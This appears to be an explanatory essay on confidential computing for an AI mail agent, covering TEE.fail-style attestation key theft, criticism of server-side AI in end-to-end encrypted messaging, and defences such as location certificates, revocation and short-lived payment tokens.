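A leak does the least damage with the credentials-only enclave, partly because that enclave never protected the mail. The user can also cancel a stolen payment token, but can't undo the exposure of the mail. In the combined layout, the separate enclave still protects the payment token from an attacker who imitates only the virtual machine, but it doesn't help if the attacker deceives the user's device first.

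Even the payment token is more useful to the attacker in this case than to an operator who misuses an intact broker. The attacker has the token itself, so they can ignore the broker's policy and are restricted only by limits set by the payment service.

AMD keeps its attestation keys out of main memory, where Intel's are exposed to an interposer. This is why TEE.fail obtained signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine but not AMD's attestation keys. The seed extraction on Milan shows that keeping the keys out of main memory is not a complete defence. A verifier is harder to deceive if it requires evidence from two vendors, as Apple does for some components, and if that evidence proves both parts belong to the same system. The GPU report borrowed in TEE.fail did not prove this.

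### The dispute over private messaging

These weaknesses matter most where a company promises that not even it can read its users' data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised such promises in September 2026 in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026). Portnoy and Klosowski contrast AI on a company's servers with end-to-end encryption, which helps to give users a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company cannot read their messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device, but some features need more computing power than a phone has, and companies offer TEEs as the solution.

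In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, dkg similarly criticizes confidential cloud computing as resting on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. The post recommends local AI as the minimum for people who want AI in their chats.

The vendors' threat models support this criticism. End-to-end encryption protects a message even from a company that owns the server and can physically open it. A TEE does not offer that protection if its maker's threat model excludes physical attacks, and Meta operates the machines. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Side Chat, a planned WhatsApp feature that will let a user get private help from Meta AI using the context of an ongoing conversation. This also affects the messages of the other person in the conversation, who may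 have relied on end-to-end encryption when writing them.

This criticism is weaker for the mail agent, because most email providers can already read the mail they store. The plumber's invoice never had the mathematical guarantee of end-to-end encryption. A confidential virtual machine still keeps out many people who could read the mail on an ordinary rented server, even if a determined insider could get around it. But the criticism applies in full for a user who exchanges end-to-end encrypted mail.

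### Limiting the damage

Data-centre security is the first defence, because an attacker who can't reach a server can't install an interposer. It works well against outsiders, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list people it may not stop, including technicians with rack access, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, and authorities who can compel access. Data-centre security also protects the user only if the quote comes from a machine in that data centre.

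A location check can establish this. Each processor has a unique identifier, and Sakurai's system lets the organisation that runs the machines sign a certificate for every identifier it recognises. The user's device verifies the quote as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier matches a certified one. A key stolen from a server bought second-hand fails this check because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's processor, which the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on SGX and TDX.

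Intel now offers something similar for SGX and TDX, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD lets registered cloud providers use attestation keys that identify the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their verified locations, and its members add machines by majority vote. Users can learn from any of these who controls a machine, but none helps if that organisation is the attacker. They therefore suit the mail agent's user better than a WhatsApp user who wants protection from Meta, because the mail agent's user may trust a cloud company's buildings more than every one of its administrators.

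If an organisation learns that someone has compromised a machine, it can revoke the machine's certificate. Sakurai points out that this is faster than reporting the problem to the processor's maker and waiting for it to act. But someone has to notice the theft first, which is difficult if the attack leaves no trace.

Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can do after the machine is revoked. Suppose an attacker imitates the broker on Monday and the cloud company revokes the machine on Thursday. A payment token valid for 90 days could still work for almost three months, unless the user cancels it. A one-hour token would stop working within an hour of the revocation. Before the revocation, the attacker could keep collecting new tokens with the same forged quote.

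While the user's phone is off, another trusted machine, such as the employer's key server, would have to issue the tokens. If the broker held a long-lived credential for renewing them, the attacker would get that too, and the tokens' short lifetimes would provide little protection.
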